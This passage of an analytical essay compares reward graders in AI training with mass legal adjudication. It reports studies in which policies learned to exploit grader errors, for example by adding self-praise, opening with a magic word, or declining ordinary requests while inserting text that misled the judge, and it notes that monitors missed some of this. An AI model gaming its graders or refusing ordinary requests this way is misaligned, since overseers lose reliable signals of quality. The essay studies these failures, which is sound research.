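Chance could explain part of the rise in the exploitation rate. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria flip from no to yes by chance. As real improvement slows, these flips make up a larger share of the new credits, so the exploitation rate could rise even if the policy gets no better at winning false credits. The rewards are harder to explain this way. In the medical run, the weak grader's scores rose sharply, while the score based on the panel's unanimous verdicts rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 in the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36.

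Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained under the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives the loss as 25%, but the scores in its table give 19%.) The policy trained under the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and barely changed afterwards. GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' rubrics, so the test is independent of the training grader and the panel but still relies on a model's judgment.

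Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical grader about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did. Their exploitation rate also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, though they reached higher panel scores. The team had the resources for only one run per configuration, so nobody knows how much these curves would vary if the training were repeated.

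The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so developers who watched only that reward would have seen no reason to stop earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no panel. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, generate answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the prompt contains only the question. The gap narrows as the policy learns to produce the kind of answer the rubric calls for without having the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the best panel score. Under the weak grader, that point came around the middle of training.

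### Which readings get through

The team collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence what each grader had failed to enforce. They sorted the descriptions into three types, which are easiest to see in the earlier example of the child's fever.

In 36% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. For example, if a criterion asks for the warning signs and advice on how quickly to act, an answer that lists only the signs gets full credit, despite the grader's instructions.

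In 35% of cases, the grader treated something missing from the answer as if it were there. For example, the answer recommends paracetamol, and the grader infers the warning against aspirin that the criterion requires.

In the remaining 29%, the grader matched the answer to the criterion too loosely. For example, a grader might accept "a suitable amount" when the criterion requires a dose by weight. Often the answer was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion.

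All three errors make a criterion easier to satisfy, and none requires a bizarre or obviously manipulative answer. A human reader might let many of them pass. The graders made these errors even though they had to write an explanation beside each verdict.

The mix of mistake types hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of limits in rubric grading generally, rather than blind spots in one model. They may be right, but language models described the mistakes and sorted them into types, so some of the similarity could come from the sorting.

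The stable mix also suggests that the policy produced more of the kinds of answer the grader was already misreading, rather than discovering a special trick.

### Planting a known mistake

Natural errors are hard to study because nobody knows the true quality of an answer or exactly which features the grader overvalues. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a bias of their own. In their experiments, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each answer against the rubric and also acts as a second judge that looks only for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is the rubric score plus 0.5 whenever the feature is present. The researchers record the two parts separately to see which one is growing.

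They tried four features: particular words or phrases, a particular layout, kind wishes and polite closings, and self-praise, such as a final remark that the answer fully meets the user's needs. They tried each feature on two tasks, instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and medical conversations (HealthBench), for a total of eight settings. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than the models Mahmoud and colleagues trained.

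In six of the eight cases, the policy began using the feature, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the onset to when the gap between total reward and ordinary score was widening and a growing share of high-scoring answers contained the feature. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Onset (step) | Benchmark score without the bonus | Benchmark score with the bonus |
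|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Medical: polite closings | 1.02 | 68 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| Medical: certain phrases | 0.91 | 91 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Medical: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

The benchmark scores come from separate tests. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and 42.8 on HealthBench, which tests medicine. Every instruction-following policy trained with a bonus ended up below its starting score, as did the medical policy that learned to praise itself. The other two medical policies improved a little, but less than they would have without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where another language model picks the better of two answers, some of these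 policies' scores barely dropped. The researchers suspect that the judging model also tends to pick answers with the same features.

The odds ratio in the table compares how common a feature is in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature appears more often in good answers. Within each task, the higher the ratio, the sooner the policy adopted the feature. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that if polite closings already tend to accompany good medical answers, rewarding good answers makes those closings more common even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise tended to come with poor answers, so only the bonus encouraged it, and it took several hundred steps longer to spread. Six runs can only suggest such a pattern, but it is a concern for anyone reviewing a grader, because the mistakes that spread fastest may be those that reward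 something good answers often contain.

In the two settings without reward hacking, the bonus went to polite closings in instruction-following tasks and to the fixed layout in medical conversations. The researchers think both features were too rare for the policy to come across them often enough. This fits the point about sampling that a generous reading has no effect until the policy happens to write something that benefits from it.

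The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect from the exponential formula, because the formula describes the end of training and not its speed. For the rewarded phrases in medical answers, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. But the three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at every bonus size tested, because the policy had trouble producing it. When researchers asked the policy directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

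The same runs show why reviewers can miss the change. A monitoring model that read samples of answers and reasoning from 16 points in training, each on its own, missed the reward hacking in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help. Agents that could compare early answers with late ones flagged a problem in all six. A polite closing looks harmless in a single answer, so reviewers have to compare early and late answers to see that nearly every answer now has one.

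Planting a bias in the grader makes the experiment clean but artificial. A bonus of 0.5 is very large when the ordinary score runs from 0 to 1, and the policy could earn it with an answer of any quality. The ordinary score is also a model's judgment, although in a small check it differed from scores given by two of the researchers by only 0.095 on average. Wang and colleagues show that a policy will find a bias of known size. The experiment with GPT-4o-mini is better evidence that the biases of unmodified graders are large enough to matter.

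### Whether a stronger grader would be enough

These problems may be specific to weak graders, in which case they should shrink as graders improve. GPT-4o-mini was already an old model when Mahmoud and colleagues published their results in 2026. Much of their evidence fits this explanation. The strong grader gave about a seventh as many false credits, its exploitation rate didn't climb, and the HealthBench score of the policy trained under it never fell back in the same way.

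Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with human experts complicates the matter. They scored the graders and the panel members against pass or fail labels from medical and science experts, giving equal weight to passes and fails. In medicine, the weak grader scored 76.3, the strong grader 80.2, and the three panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. The science results were similar.

By this test the strong grader was as good as the panel judging it. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong grader may therefore be the panel's own mistakes, or cases where reasonable judges differ. That makes the strong grader look better than the exploitation rate implies. But only four points in medicine and under six in science separated the weak grader from the strong one, and the two produced very different training runs. A grader's average accuracy on a fixed set of answers is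 evidently a poor forecast of what happens when a policy trains against it. (The experts had labelled answers from older models under other rubrics, so the scores don't transfer exactly.)

The exponential formula suggests why. One grader might make random mistakes in 5% of its verdicts, while another is wrong in only 0.5%, but always in favour of answers that end by declaring themselves complete. The second grader would score higher on an accuracy test. But a policy trained under it can learn to add the declaration to every answer, while the first grader's random mistakes leave nothing to exploit. Better graders help to the extent that they remove such predictable errors, which a lower overall error rate doesn't guarantee.

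Reward hacking can also happen without any mistake by the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained under the strong grader with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

When they rated answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. Its average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones.

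The likely cause is how the rubrics were written. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Less than 9% goes to checking that the answer is correct or leaves out what doesn't belong. A rubric writer can easily list ten facts that a good answer includes, but would find it much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading or long-winded. A longer answer has more chances to match items on the list, and it loses few points for the errors that come with the extra length. The evidence for this is correlational, since the team didn't retrain the policy on rebalanced rubrics.

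The judges without a rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions probably explain some of their preference for the untrained model. With the same instructions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. Even so, a loss of factual accuracy in medical advice is hard to dismiss as a difference in stylistic preference.

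With the strong grader, overall quality fell about half as much in medicine and about four-fifths less in science, but judges without a rubric still didn't prefer the trained policy in either subject. Even a flawless grader would have to award many of the same credits, because the longer answers contain what the rubrics list. The legal equivalent is a badly drafted statute that judges apply correctly, a problem that appointing better judges wouldn't fix.

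## What changes when verdicts number in the millions

The harm from a grader's mistakes depends partly on how many verdicts it gives, and a published training run shows roughly how many that can be.

### A million cases in a day and a half

In each of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went through 12,519 prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt on every pass, for a total of 1,001,520 answers. Rubrics averaged about 26 criteria, so the grader returned an estimated 26 million verdicts per run. A run took about a day and a half, so the grader returned some 200 verdicts a second. Each of the nearly 500 updates to the policy's weights was based on more than 50,000 verdicts.

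*Overcoming Gridlock*, a law review article on the US Social Security Administration's (SSA) disability programmes, calls the agency's adjudicative system the largest in the Western world. According to SSA's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals*, the agency completed 395,000 hearings that year, and a decision took 284 days on average. A hearing decision rests on several findings, so it compares better with a whole graded answer than with a single verdict. Counted that way, one small training run graded as many answers as SSA completes hearings in two and a half years. The gap narrows if the count includes the 2.4 million initial disability claims the agency also completed.

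Law has some experience of deciding cases in bulk, and much of it is discouraging. Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, wrote that a neutral observer might think the disability system "wildly out of control". Judges' award rates varied widely, and federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the denials that claimants appealed to them. At a 2020 symposium of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a speaker recalled Mashaw's earlier finding that outcomes depended more on who decided a case than on its facts, and his conclusion that individual appeals do very little about systematic error. Approval rates still vary widely. Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, a third-party tabulation of agency data, gives rates from 8.6% to 98.2% among 1,000 judges in the year to July 2026, though some of that range reflects differences in the cases they heard.

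Mashaw proposed managing the whole caseload instead of adding more rights for each claimant, an approach he called bureaucratic rationality. Officials would follow centrally written rules, and the agency would keep checking the results. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement* (1973) had already called for standards of accuracy, timeliness and fairness, and for continuous evaluation of decisions against them. The SSA later adopted a "grid" that combines a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity into a finding. Mashaw conceded that under a strict grid, the outcome of a claim could depend on whether the claimant was 44 or 45, but the actual grid lets judges depart from it in several ways.

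A reward grader resembles Mashaw's bureaucracy more than a court. A single model applies the same instructions to all million answers, so no answer is marked down because it happened to get a harsh judge. But the model tends to make mistakes in the same direction each time, whereas the mistakes of a thousand judges vary.

### What one verdict does to the weights

Group-relative training scores an answer only against the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers, and the grader gives seven of them 0.6 and the eighth 0.7 because of one mistaken credit. The average is 0.6125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Without the mistake, all eight scores would have been equal and these answers would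 not have changed the policy.

The size of the mistake has no effect on these numbers. If one answer is ahead by $\delta$ in a group of $n$ otherwise equal answers, it stands $\delta(n-1)/n$ above the average, the others stand $\delta/n$ below it, and the spread is $\delta\sqrt{n-1}/n$. Dividing gives

$$A_{\text{lucky}}=\sqrt{n-1},\qquad A_{\text{other}}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

and $\delta$ has cancelled out. In a group of 16, the lucky answer gets +3.87, even if the false credit was for the least important of 26 criteria. (The algorithm adds a tiny constant to the spread so that it never divides by zero, which makes a difference only when $\delta$ is tiny too.)

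Groups of exactly equal answers are uncommon under a long rubric. Group-relative training divides score differences by the spread of scores in the group, so if the spread is already 0.1, a false credit worth 0.04 moves an answer by only about 0.4. A mistake therefore has the most effect when the answers are nearly equal. Mashaw argued that errors in close cases do little harm in the disability system, because a claimant near the line could reasonably win or lose. Under group-relative training, however, a trivial error between near-equal answers has as much effect as a large one.

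Some versions of the algorithm avoid this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division by the spread. For the group of eight, the results are:

| Size of the false credit | Lucky answer and others, with division | Lucky answer and others, without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.088 and −0.013 |
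| 0.05 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.044 and −0.006 |
| 0.01 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.009 and −0.001 |

Without the division, a small error has a small effect, but it still pushes the policy in the same direction. Another variant, DAPO, discards any group whose answers all receive the same reward, since such a group gives the policy no training signal. But if the grader wrongly credits one answer in a group whose answers all deserve the same reward, DAPO keeps the group.

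Group-relative scoring is a form of grading on a curve, and Mashaw considered a curve for disability judges. The SSA could have told every judge to grant between, say, 30% and 40% of claims each month, which would have nearly eliminated the disparities between judges. He objected that disability insurance is an individual entitlement and that a quota would make claimants compete with one another. In training, the curve does cancel out uniform generosity, because a grader that gives every answer to a prompt an extra 0.1 also raises the average by 0.1. But the answers also compete with one another. Wrongly granting one claimant a pension costs taxpayers money but doesn't affect the next claimant's rights, whereas wrongly crediting one answer in the group of eight makes seven sound answers less likely.

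### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that add up

With more than 50,000 verdicts behind each update, it's natural to expect single mistakes to wash out. If they are independent of one another and of how the answer is written, they mostly do. Let $g^*$ be the correct verdict on a criterion (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $g$ the grader's verdict. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the grader credits an unmet criterion and $\rho^-$ the chance that it denies a met one. Then the average verdict is

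$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid g^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,g^*$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the first term and leaves the correct signal multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which statisticians call the Youden index. As long as $J$ is positive, the policy learns the right thing, but more slowly.

The formula gives a rough test of whether the errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs were of this harmless sort. If the untrained policy really met about 29% of the criteria, the weak medical grader's starting error rates (10.3% false credits and 6.8% false denials) put $\rho^+$ at about 0.15, $\rho^-$ at about 0.23 and $J$ at about 0.62. The same sum for the strong grader gives 0.82. With random errors, the weak grader should have trained the policy about three-quarters as fast and got it to much the same place. Instead, the panel's score peaked halfway through and then slipped, which slower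 learning doesn't explain. (The values of $J$ are approximate, because the 29% comes from a related set of prompts.)

Errors that go together behave differently. If each of $N$ verdicts has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $c$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-c}{N}+c\right)$$

Averaging more verdicts reduces the error from independent mistakes but not the error from shared ones. With 50,000 verdicts, a correlation of only 0.01 between mistakes makes the typical error in the average about 22 times as large as it would be if the mistakes were independent.

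Adding more graders runs into the same limit. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading models, used together as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Mashaw had suggested rotating panels for disability cases because a majority vote evens out differences in outlook among judges. A majority vote does less to improve grading when the models share an outlook.

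Even a shared error can be harmless if it affects all the answers to a prompt equally, because subtracting the group average removes it. The damaging errors consistently favour one kind of answer over others to the same prompt, which is the bias distinguished earlier from noise. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with long decimal sums, which a program can check exactly. They added chosen errors to the program's verdicts and trained two small models on the result.

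Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the policy stopped using that format. Predictable false credits did lasting harm. When the checker passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it, and nearly every answer then scored full marks, which left nothing to learn from. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the number it would have printed. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a sound checker. The policy did not learn to exploit a word that earned false credit only half the time. Egashira and colleagues got similar results with Dr. GRPO, so leaving out the division by the spread does not prevent the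 problem.

The experiment used sums with one right answer, which are far from medical rubrics, and a checker with a magic word, which nobody would build on purpose. It is still useful because the researchers knew every error rate exactly, and the rates didn't predict the outcome. Training could collapse even when the checker very rarely gave false credit at the start. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number only stalled learning, while a lopsided version with a lower error rate could ruin it.

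An average accuracy figure also mixes up false credits and false denials. Among the candidate graders that Mahmoud and colleagues tried on medical answers, GPT-5-mini agreed with the reference panel on 91.0% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4%. The one with the better average gave false credits in 7.7% of verdicts, against 5.0% for the other. (The team didn't train a policy against either, so which would have done more harm is unknown.)

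Averages have misled agencies too. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals had a team of lawyers review randomly chosen draft decisions so that judges could correct legal errors before the decisions went out. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 600,000 of the board's cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Internal records suggested that this was because meeting the board's performance measure, called "accuracy", conflicted with correcting errors. The same researchers concluded in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) that the board used the programme mainly to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

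Random errors aren't always harmless either. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards, while another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a study of programming tasks, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered scores by less than two points, but flipping the rewards for 10% of single answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Comparing rewards within each group may explain part of that difference. If all the answers in a group are correct and every reward flips, the rewards are still equal and the group doesn't change the policy, whereas a single flipped reward pushes the policy at full strength in the wrong direction.

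### Where the past decisions are kept

A court that decides many cases also accumulates precedents. Caputo uses an old definition of a precedent as an earlier case that may serve as an example or a rule for later ones. Under *stare decisis*, higher courts' decisions bind lower courts, and a court gives weight to its own past decisions. The doctrine has force because judges sometimes have to follow decisions they disagree with.

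The grader carries nothing over from one verdict to the next, because each message it receives contains only the answer it is grading, not even the 15 other answers to the same prompt. Any consistency comes from using the same model each time. That may be enough for it to count "a suitable amount" of paracetamol as a dose fairly consistently. But if it accepts the phrase in one answer and rejects it in the next, no step in the process compares the two verdicts.

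The policy's weights retain something from past verdicts, but unlike a law report, they don't keep each verdict separate. A lawyer can look up a precedent, argue that the new case is different, or ask a higher court to overrule it. Nobody can look up the verdicts that made a policy vague about doses, because each update blends tens of thousands of verdicts into one small change to the same weights. Caputo mentions in a footnote the civil-law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, under which past decisions gain authority only after a long series of similar ones. He raises it as a possible model for aligning AI, but it also describes fairly well how a policy picks up a habit. A single false credit among 26 million has little effect on the policy, but a hundred thousand for the same vague phrasing probably have a lasting one.

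### Undoing a verdict

A court that reverses a judgment can usually give the parties some remedy. Mashaw notes that in the disability system, a claimant who wins late may receive back payments, and the agency can recover money it paid by mistake. Both remedies are partial. He also describes reviewers who looked at awards only after payment had begun, when the agency could no longer correct the wrong ones.

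A wrong verdict in training is harder to reverse, because everything after it depends on it. If $\theta_t$ stands for the policy's weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the direction that step's verdicts indicate, and $\eta$ for the size of the step, then

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\, g_t(\theta_t)$$

Suppose a developer learns at step 400 of training that a verdict at step 100 was wrong. The exact remedy is to go back to step 100 and train again from there. Subtracting the verdict's share of the update isn't enough, because that update changed the policy. From step 101 on, the grader scored slightly different answers, and each later update depended on those scores.

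Developers can choose among saved copies of a model, which is an advantage over courts. Under the weak medical grader, Mahmoud and colleagues could pick a good copy without the panel by comparing the policy with and without the rubric in its prompt. Across three policy sizes, the copy chosen this way scored at most 0.13 points below the best panel score on a 100-point scale, while the copy with the highest training reward scored up to 1.81 points below it.

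Going back to the policy's peak recovers what it lost afterward, but the peak isn't free of error. Under the weak grader, well over a third of the new credits were already false at the first measurement. The policy trained under that grader reached its peak HealthBench score of 0.293 at step 200. By then, the policy trained under the strong grader had already reached 0.303 and was still improving.

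A developer can also discard the policy and repeat the whole run with a corrected grader. The medical run took a day and a half on 16 processors, and no court could retry a million cases in that time. A rerun also does more than a reversal on appeal, because the new policy was never trained on the wrong verdicts. But larger models need more computation. The largest policy in the experiment took about four days on 32 processors, so this remedy may rarely be practical for a very large system.

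Rerunning training with the same grader would mostly reproduce the same habits, so the developer has to find out what went wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the information available during training is, in general, not enough to detect the wrong answers a checker accepts, so separate audits have to supply information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to build a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. The correction works only if it outweighs the pull of the mistaken reward, whereas a court's reversal does not have to outweigh the original verdict to take effect.

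Audits could also come before an update instead of after it. Mashaw used invented figures to weigh the same choice for disability awards. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year, benefits last 60 months, and review before payment removes errors from 2% of cases, against 1% for review afterwards. Reviewing afterwards would then add 1% × 100,000 × 60 = 60,000 months of wrong decisions, while holding back a 5% sample for three months would add at most 5% × 100,000 × 3 = 15,000 months of delay. The agency still reviewed afterwards, and Mashaw suspected that it didn't want to prolong the wait for people who had already waited for a hearing. The usual reason for late review is much weaker in a training run, because no claimants need money and pausing an update while a stronger model checks a sample of verdicts takes little besides computing time.

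### Giving the grader decided cases

Even if a grader has no memory, a search program could find similar answers that someone had already judged and add them, with their verdicts, to the grader's message before each call. Caputo points to two papers that bring case-based reasoning to AI alignment, *Case Repositories* by Feng and colleagues and *Case Law Grounding* by Chen and Zhang. He discloses that he has since begun working with the researchers who wrote them. Neither paper is specifically about reward graders, but the technique needs little change to apply to them.

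Giving the grader earlier rulings would help most where a criterion is unclear. A person would decide once whether "the usual dose for an average four-year-old" counts as a dose by body weight, and the grader would receive that ruling whenever a similar phrase appeared. The policy would then earn rewards under an interpretation that a person had chosen.

An archive of rulings is awkward to build when each rubric applies to a single prompt. The 12,519 medical prompts have about 325,000 criteria, and the grader applies each one to only 80 answers in the whole run. No one could rule on every criterion in advance. A useful archive would have to settle recurring types of question, such as whether a vague quantity ever satisfies a criterion that asks for a specific one, and the search program would have to recognise the same type of question in different medical wording.

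It also matters who decided the stored cases. If the archive consists of the grader's own earlier verdicts, the grader becomes more consistent, but one false credit can then support the next, and errors that might have been independent become correlated. In a court, an opponent can point out that a precedent was mistaken, but nobody has that role in the rubric loop. Rulings from experts or a stronger panel keep the grader from building on its own mistakes, though a panel of similar models may share its blind spots. Any fixed archive also covers only the answers people had seen when they compiled it, while training keeps producing new ones.

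A verdict recorded only as yes or no is a weak precedent. If the archive records that an answer with "half a teaspoon" passed, the record doesn't show whether it passed because it gave an amount, because the amount suited the child's weight, or because whoever judged it was lenient. Judges give reasons partly so that later judges can tell which facts mattered. The grader also writes an explanation beside each verdict, and an archive could store those explanations, provided they describe what actually decided the verdict.

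## Whether written reasons restrain a grader

A grader's explanations are worth storing only if they describe what decided its verdicts. Lawyers also expect a judge's written reasons to make the judge think harder, commit the court to a general principle, let a higher court check the decision, and tell people how to behave in future. Some of these effects depend on things that a training run lacks, so a grader that explains every verdict does not offer all the same protection, though it may seem to.

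### What reasons do in a court

Wald (1995) drew on her own experience on the federal appeals court in Washington in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric*. Judges agree on a result after reading the briefs and hearing argument, but she thought the true test came when one of them had to reason it out on paper. Sometimes the writer changes the rationale, or even the result, because "it just won't write". Wald also thought other judges need written reasons, because more than 800 federal judges are supposed to read the same laws in the same way, and a higher court can correct a lower one only if it knows why the lower court ruled as it did.

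The legal theorist Frederick Schauer developed the idea that a court commits itself when it gives reasons, first in "Giving Reasons" (1995) and later in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He points out that a reason nearly always covers more than the decision it supports. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol implies that she has grounds to prescribe one to other patients with high cholesterol. When the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives in 1965, it relied on a right to privacy, and lawyers could then invoke that right in cases unrelated to contraception.

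Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people rely on it. The commitment isn't absolute. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when a court enforces it, but it later declined to apply that reasoning to wills and trespass. Still, a court that drops its stated ground can be accused of being unprincipled, and a lawyer arguing against a court's own earlier words starts at a disadvantage. People outside the case also use those words to learn what the law is and judge whether a dispute is worth taking to court. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, draws on Schauer's article and adds that reasons can show respect for their recipients, a purpose with no obvious counterpart in AI training.

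Courts often rule without giving reasons. In its 2006 term the Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions, and it usually turns a petition down without explaining why. Juries give no reasons, and a trial judge rules on an objection with one word. Workload explains much of this, but Schauer also cites commitment, because a court that gives a broad reason limits what it can do in later cases it can't foresee. A grader can explain 200 verdicts a second partly because its explanations don't limit its later verdicts.

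### Graders that explain their scores

Conventional reward models take a question and an answer and output only a score. Many newer graders are language models that write text, from which a program extracts the score, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes. *JudgeLRM* (2025) instructs its grader to reason step by step about two assistants' answers before scoring each from 1 to 10, and not to favour an answer for its position, length or style. *Libra* (2025) trains the graders themselves with reinforcement learning, so that they learn to reason before they rate or rank.

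The order of the explanation and the score matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The explanation can therefore affect the score only if it comes first; otherwise it can only justify a score the model has already given.

When a court publishes an opinion, it normally gives reasons, people read them, and they bind the court later. In training, one of these can be true without the others. A grader may write a careful explanation that nobody reads, because the program extracts only the score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the reward depends only on the yes-or-no verdicts.

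Some developers do have the explanation read. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a grader compares two answers and writes a critique that ends in a choice. One model lists up to five decisive points that a good critique should address, all of which must be checkable against the answers. A second model, the verifier, reads the critique without its final choice and labels how the critique handles each point. The grader then uses these labels to revise its critique. Because the verifier can't see the choice, it has to assess the reasons and can't simply approve a critique for reaching the expected result. This does check the reasoning, much as Wald wanted reviewing judges to do. But the points concern one pair of answers, so even a critique that passes doesn't bind the grader when it compares the next pair.

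### A controlled test of graders that reason

Wald thought that writing reasons disciplined judges. If it also disciplines AI graders, a grader that reasons before scoring should be harder for a policy to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their "gold-standard judge" was GPT-OSS-120B, the same large model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong grader. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these scored examples to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

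The judges without reasoning learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold judge's score, $\hat s$ is the smaller judge's, and 81 is the square of the largest possible error. The team then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results on 1,000 new prompts.

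Most policies trained under judges without reasoning eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Policies trained under the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge too. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

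| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Did its policies end with high gold scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, with the imitation stage | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, with the imitation stage | 89.3 | Yes |

Two of the reasoning judges had nearly the same agreement with the gold judge (86.0 and 85.9) but opposite effects. So a judge needed to have learned the gold judge's way of reasoning, not just to write out some reasoning. Judges that imitated brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, also allowed more reward hacking than those that imitated long reasoning, averaging 982. Reasoning at that length takes a lot of compute, and by default the team used as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the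 policy.

The team inspected more than 100 answers from the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B under the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy used a strategy it had learned in training: it declined an ordinary request and added text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the answer. Liu and colleagues attribute the reasoning-trained policies' high gold scores to such answers. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the pattern didn't help.

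The answers misled a different judge too. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and a little behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It managed only 39.1% on hard prompts. In another run, where the reasoning judge compared answers two at a time, the policy reached 90.8% and 86.2%, close to o3 on both. (Policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't do as well on this benchmark, which the team puts down to the starting model.)

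Reasoning therefore changed what the policy had to do for a high score, but didn't make a high score a reliable sign of a good answer. A policy trained with a non-reasoning judge learned answers that scored well with that judge but not with the gold judge, while a policy trained with a reasoning judge learned answers that scored well with both. One possible explanation is that a small judge that imitates a large one's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy trained against the small judge learns to exploit the large one too. The experiment doesn't test this, and the gold judge can't settle it because the policy learned to inflate its scores.

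Another worry is that a grader that has resisted exploitation so far may still be exploited later in training. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which the team interprets as the point where the policies found an effective strategy. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, in which the strong grader held up well, ended after about 490 updates, though the two set-ups differ too much to compare step for step.

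Wald would probably not have expected a written explanation to restrain a grader much. About three-quarters of the federal appeals courts' decisions on the merits in the year to September 1994 were unpublished. These decisions couldn't serve as precedents, and judges often finished them within hours. She thought that writing up a settled result in this way invited "no backward looks or self-doubt". *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) likewise attributes the expected effect of reasons to the act of writing and the accountability that follows from it, but a grader writes its reasons without being accountable for them.

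### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

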